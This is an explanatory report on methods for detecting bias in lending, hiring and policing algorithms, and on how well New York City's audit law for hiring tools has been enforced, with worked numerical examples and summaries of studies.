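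The copy makes no errors when measured against the labels, while the correct model appears too lenient towards group B. The correct model appears to have wrongly accepted 50 people from A and 150 from B, but these are the people the screeners overlooked. An organisation that adjusted the correct model until its error rates matched across the groups would reintroduce the screeners' bias. This is the main reason for checking the labels first.

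### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

An outcome test compares the later results of people an organisation accepted from different groups. Lenders can use repayment as the measure, which avoids relying on anyone's opinion. If a lender holds group B to a higher standard than group A, B's borrowers should repay more often than A's.

A lending standard determines who only just gets a loan, but the test averages over everyone who gets one. Most borrowers clear the standard easily, and groups can differ in how many do so. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants with the following chances of repaying, which the lender can see.

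| Chance of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 200 |
| 80% | 300 | 500 |
| 60% | 200 | 300 |

The next table shows what an outcome test would find under two lending policies.

| Lowest chance the lender accepts | Repayment rate, borrowers from A | Repayment rate, borrowers from B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for both groups | 89.4% | 84.3% |
| 60% for A, 80% for B | 83.5% | 84.3% |

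When the lender treats everyone alike, the test suggests that it favours B. The test detects almost no bias when the lender refuses 300 people from B with the same prospects as 200 people it accepts from A, because the repayment rates almost match. It is better to compare people who only just got a loan, as in Blattner and Nelson's study of bank inspections, but few organisations can identify them reliably.

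Error rates have a similar problem. When the lender applies the same 80 per cent standard to everyone, it refuses 14 per cent of the people in A who would have repaid and 23 per cent of those in B. The ICO warns that some fairness measures conflict, so no model can satisfy them all. An organisation has to choose which measure matters for its decision, preferably before it sees the results.

### Comparing people of equal risk

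Another approach is to compare equally qualified people. Analysts often do this by controlling for everything on file, which can hide the practice they are looking for. Duke Power, the company in the US Supreme Court's 1971 disparate-impact case, required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with performance. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have found a much smaller racial gap in promotions.

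Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a way round this. They first use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, meaning the chance of the outcome the decision-maker cares about. They then compare decisions across groups while holding only that estimate equal:

chance of the decision = group effect + weight × estimated risk.

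When an analysis controls for expected performance, a feature such as a diploma counts only as far as it predicts performance. At the imaginary firm with the rule about unbroken employment, controlling for work history would hide the gap of 20 percentage points between men and women. If work history does not predict performance and the men and women are equally able, controlling for expected performance instead would show the whole gap.

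The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the White people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. Controlling for everything the officers had recorded reduced the gap to 3 to 4 points, but officers had often recorded things like "furtive movements", which correlated with race but hardly predicted weapons. When the researchers controlled for the estimated chance of carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points, larger than the raw gap, because the White people stopped were more likely to be armed.

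Officers knew things they did not record, and nobody knows whether the people they didn't frisk had weapons. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to overturn the result. Even an average error of 0.7 percentage points, which is large given that only 1.7 per cent of frisks found a weapon, would leave a gap of at least 7.5 points.

The method needs an outcome that is measured without bias. Whether someone has a weapon can be checked directly, but an employer that estimated "risk" from biased performance ratings would count the bias as a justification. The result can also depend on the level of risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true at high risk, so no single figure describes the disparity between the two groups.

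### Changing one application at a time

An auditor with access to the model can edit a single application and see whether its score changes. This is a cheaper form of the matched-application test, and the auditor can run it on real applications. If the tool scores the same CV differently on different attempts, the auditor has to submit each version many times and compare the average scores.

To test for sex bias in a language model that reads applicants' names, an auditor only needs to change the name. A blind model has no field for sex, so the auditor has to change proxies for sex instead, and it isn't obvious which ones. A test that changes only the school sport could miss many other clues, but changing the degree and work history as well would alter the applicant's real qualifications.

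*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a program that looks for individual decisions that bias may have altered. The program resets a person's protected characteristics and listed proxies to a baseline meant to represent the favoured group, leaves everything else unchanged and scores the person again. It flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off. Crossing the cut-off matters because a candidate far below it can lose ten points for being a woman without any effect on the result, while a candidate just below it can lose the job over a single point.

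Barach tested the program on a model trained on Adult, a public data set of US census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for passing a hiring screen. The program flagged 8.0 per cent of decisions, but only 0.9 per cent were rejections that would have become acceptances. The other 7.1 per cent must have been acceptances that would have become rejections, which is odd if the reset moves everyone to the favoured group. This is probably because the program treats people of 40 and over as disadvantaged, as US employment law does, but older people in census data tend to earn more, so resetting their age lowers their scores.

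Ranking decisions could still help an employer with little time for review. Checking the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest shifts found 55 per cent of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6 per cent when reviewers picked people by group. The comparison is biased in the program's favour, because the calculation that ranks the decisions also defines who counts as wrongly rejected.

Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the rest of the gap to features the program had treated as merit, such as education and hours worked, which also correlate with sex. That remaining gap may reflect both bias and real differences in what predicts income, and the program cannot separate them. Barach trained the audited models and used no hiring data, so the figures are weak evidence about commercial tools.

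### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An auditor can also ask whether the organisation could have used a fairer model that worked equally well. Two models can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 applicants, 250 of them suited. Two models each wrongly reject 100 suited people and make no other errors, so both are 90 per cent accurate. The first wrongly rejects 20 people from A and 80 from B, so it selects 230 from A and 170 from B, an impact ratio of 0.74. The second wrongly rejects 50 from each group, so it selects 200 from each and has an impact ratio of 1.

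The legal term for the second model is "less discriminatory alternative". In a US employment case based on disparate impact, the person suing first shows a disparity. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a business need. The person suing can still win by proving that an alternative would have met the need with less disparity.

The simplest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to train the same kind of model many times. Random choices during training, such as which examples to use, make each version slightly different. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) did this with public data on income, employment and mortgages in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 per cent between the fairest and least fair versions, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent.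 After about 60 versions, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a per cent.

The main contribution of Hays and colleagues is a rule for when a developer can stop training new models to reduce the gap. The developer sets the cost of training one more model and the value of reducing the gap, and the rule gives an upper limit on the likely gain from another attempt. When that limit falls below the cost, the developer can stop and show a court the calculation. Each model in the study cost a tiny fraction of a cent to train but learned from only 3,000 records. Hays and colleagues expect training more models to bring smaller gains with the much larger data sets that lenders use, because models trained on more data differ less.

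In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. However, a developer with full information about the population could efficiently get very close. They also proved that accuracy and lower disparity unavoidably conflict only when a model is already extremely accurate, so a firm cannot simply claim that accuracy requires disparity.

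In one study, researchers trained 100 versions of a model, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of data and measured its gap on another. On the Adult data, its gap was between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average version's, and some of the chosen models were also more useful to the firm. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, there was no significant improvement. Even on the Adult data, the chosen version was the fairest of the 100 only 30 to 73 per cent of the time. A firm acting in good faith may therefore discard a model that would have been fairer.

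A claimant, by contrast, may be tempted to propose a model that looks better on existing records. Building one is almost always possible, because a sufficiently complicated model can memorise those records. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts cannot judge an alternative by its measured performance alone and must also ask whether it is a reasonable model that would work on new applicants.

Most claimants lack the money and the employer data to build a rival model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose that claimants prove a better model exists without building it. Claimants would train as few as seven small models, fit a formula for the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness, and extrapolate it to a model the size of the employer's. They would still need a sample of the employer's training data. So far the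 researchers have tested the formula only on synthetic data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a better model exists, designed for the finite data that regulators have.

In practice, lenders often search less thoroughly. Most lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews removed one feature at a time and retrained the model, which has little effect when the information is spread over many features. A few trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. Some modellers refused to accept any loss of performance. One participant complained that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it, but would not accept such a loss to reduce a disparity.

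Many lenders kept group data from the people who built their models, to avoid disparate treatment. When a model failed a bias test, its builders might hear only that they had to change it, not what was wrong.

All these searches measure accuracy against the labels. In the screeners example, the correct model had a larger measured error than the biased one, so a search that allowed no loss of measured accuracy would have rejected the correct model.

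### When nobody has recorded group membership

Most of these tests require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. Outside mortgages, US lenders rarely have data on race, so they estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black then rise from even to 4 to 1, which is an 80 per cent chance.

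Errors in labelling applicants by race can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of White applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the two groups are equal in size and the method mislabels a random fifth of each as the other, the approval rate is 76 per cent for applicants labelled White and 64 per cent for those labelled Black. The measured ratio is then 0.84, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8.

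The method's errors are not random, so they can also exaggerate a gap. It is more likely to misclassify Black people as White if they live in mostly White neighbourhoods. If those people are richer than other Black applicants, the applicants it correctly labels as Black will be poorer than Black applicants in general, and lenders will refuse them more often. Analysts can reduce some errors by using the probability that a person belongs to each group instead of assigning them to one, but this does not remove the link between race, address and income.

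Surnames and addresses are also of little help in estimating disability or religion. Participants told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. The researchers add that an accepted way to estimate race gives lenders a reason not to ask people about it.

Asking people directly is usually better if they are willing to answer. The ICO describes an employer that wants to know whether its CV-scoring tool disadvantages people of certain religions. The employer asks a sample of applicants about their religious beliefs, which UK law permits under an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity. The sample has to be large enough for the z-test to detect a gap, and people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

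### What New York City's audits have shown

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States.

The audits cover only a small part of what an organisation would need to know. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that they measure disparate impact only by race and gender. An employer could publish an audit with perfect results for a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants, or that was trained on worthless labels.

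Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one. Some of the others may not need one. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Many employers also lack data on applicants' race and gender. A missing audit therefore does not prove a violation, which makes the law hard to enforce.

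The most recent official findings on enforcement of Local Law 144 come from the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found little proactive enforcement, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

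According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. A system that relies on complaints will therefore receive few from these applicants.

In lending, by contrast, US regulators have inspected banks routinely without waiting for a complaint. Compliance staff interviewed by Black and colleagues said these examinations drove their work far more than lawsuits did. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for disparate impact from its regulation on credit discrimination, so lenders may now do less of this work. The change does not settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits disparate impact, though Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently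 found that it does.

New York's agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more funding and staff and is enforcing consumer and worker law more aggressively in general. There is no published evidence yet that more employers are auditing their hiring tools as a result.

### Why bias may be easier to find in a model than in a person

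In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue that algorithms can increase discrimination but can also make it easier to detect. A manager who rejects an applicant may not know the real reason, and nobody can replay the decision with a different name on the application. A model's builder has to specify what it predicts, which examples it learns from and which features it receives. An investigator can examine those choices and rerun the model on altered applications.

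The examples in lending and health care support this. Researchers could trace the racial bias in the health-care software to the outcome it was trained to predict because that outcome was written down, and they could train new models to test the effect of predicting a different one. When Bhutta and colleagues studied loan officers who overruled automated recommendations, they had to infer the officers' reasons from differences between lenders.

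The advantage depends on conditions that often don't hold. In their longer paper, *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues write that the benefits "do not happen automatically" and require suitable rules. Someone has to keep the training data and past versions of the model, as Earnest must now do, and investigators need access to them. In the cases Cen and colleagues describe, developers treat these as trade secrets. Investigators also need to know which groups people belong to, and they need a measure of success that does not come from the same biased judgements.

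Language models weaken part of the argument that bias is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. An employer that uses one to rank applicants did not choose its training text and may never have defined a target beyond "the best candidates". Jung and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that such a model's recommendations correspond to valid estimates of productivity. An investigator can still test the model for bias by submitting the same application under a thousand names, which no one can do with a human recruiter.

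Many organisations use a model and a person together to make decisions. If a recruiter makes the final choice, for example, an investigator needs a record of the model's score, the recruiter's choice and whether the recruiter saw the score before choosing. Without that record, the organisation can find a disparity but be unable to tell whether the model or the recruiter caused it.
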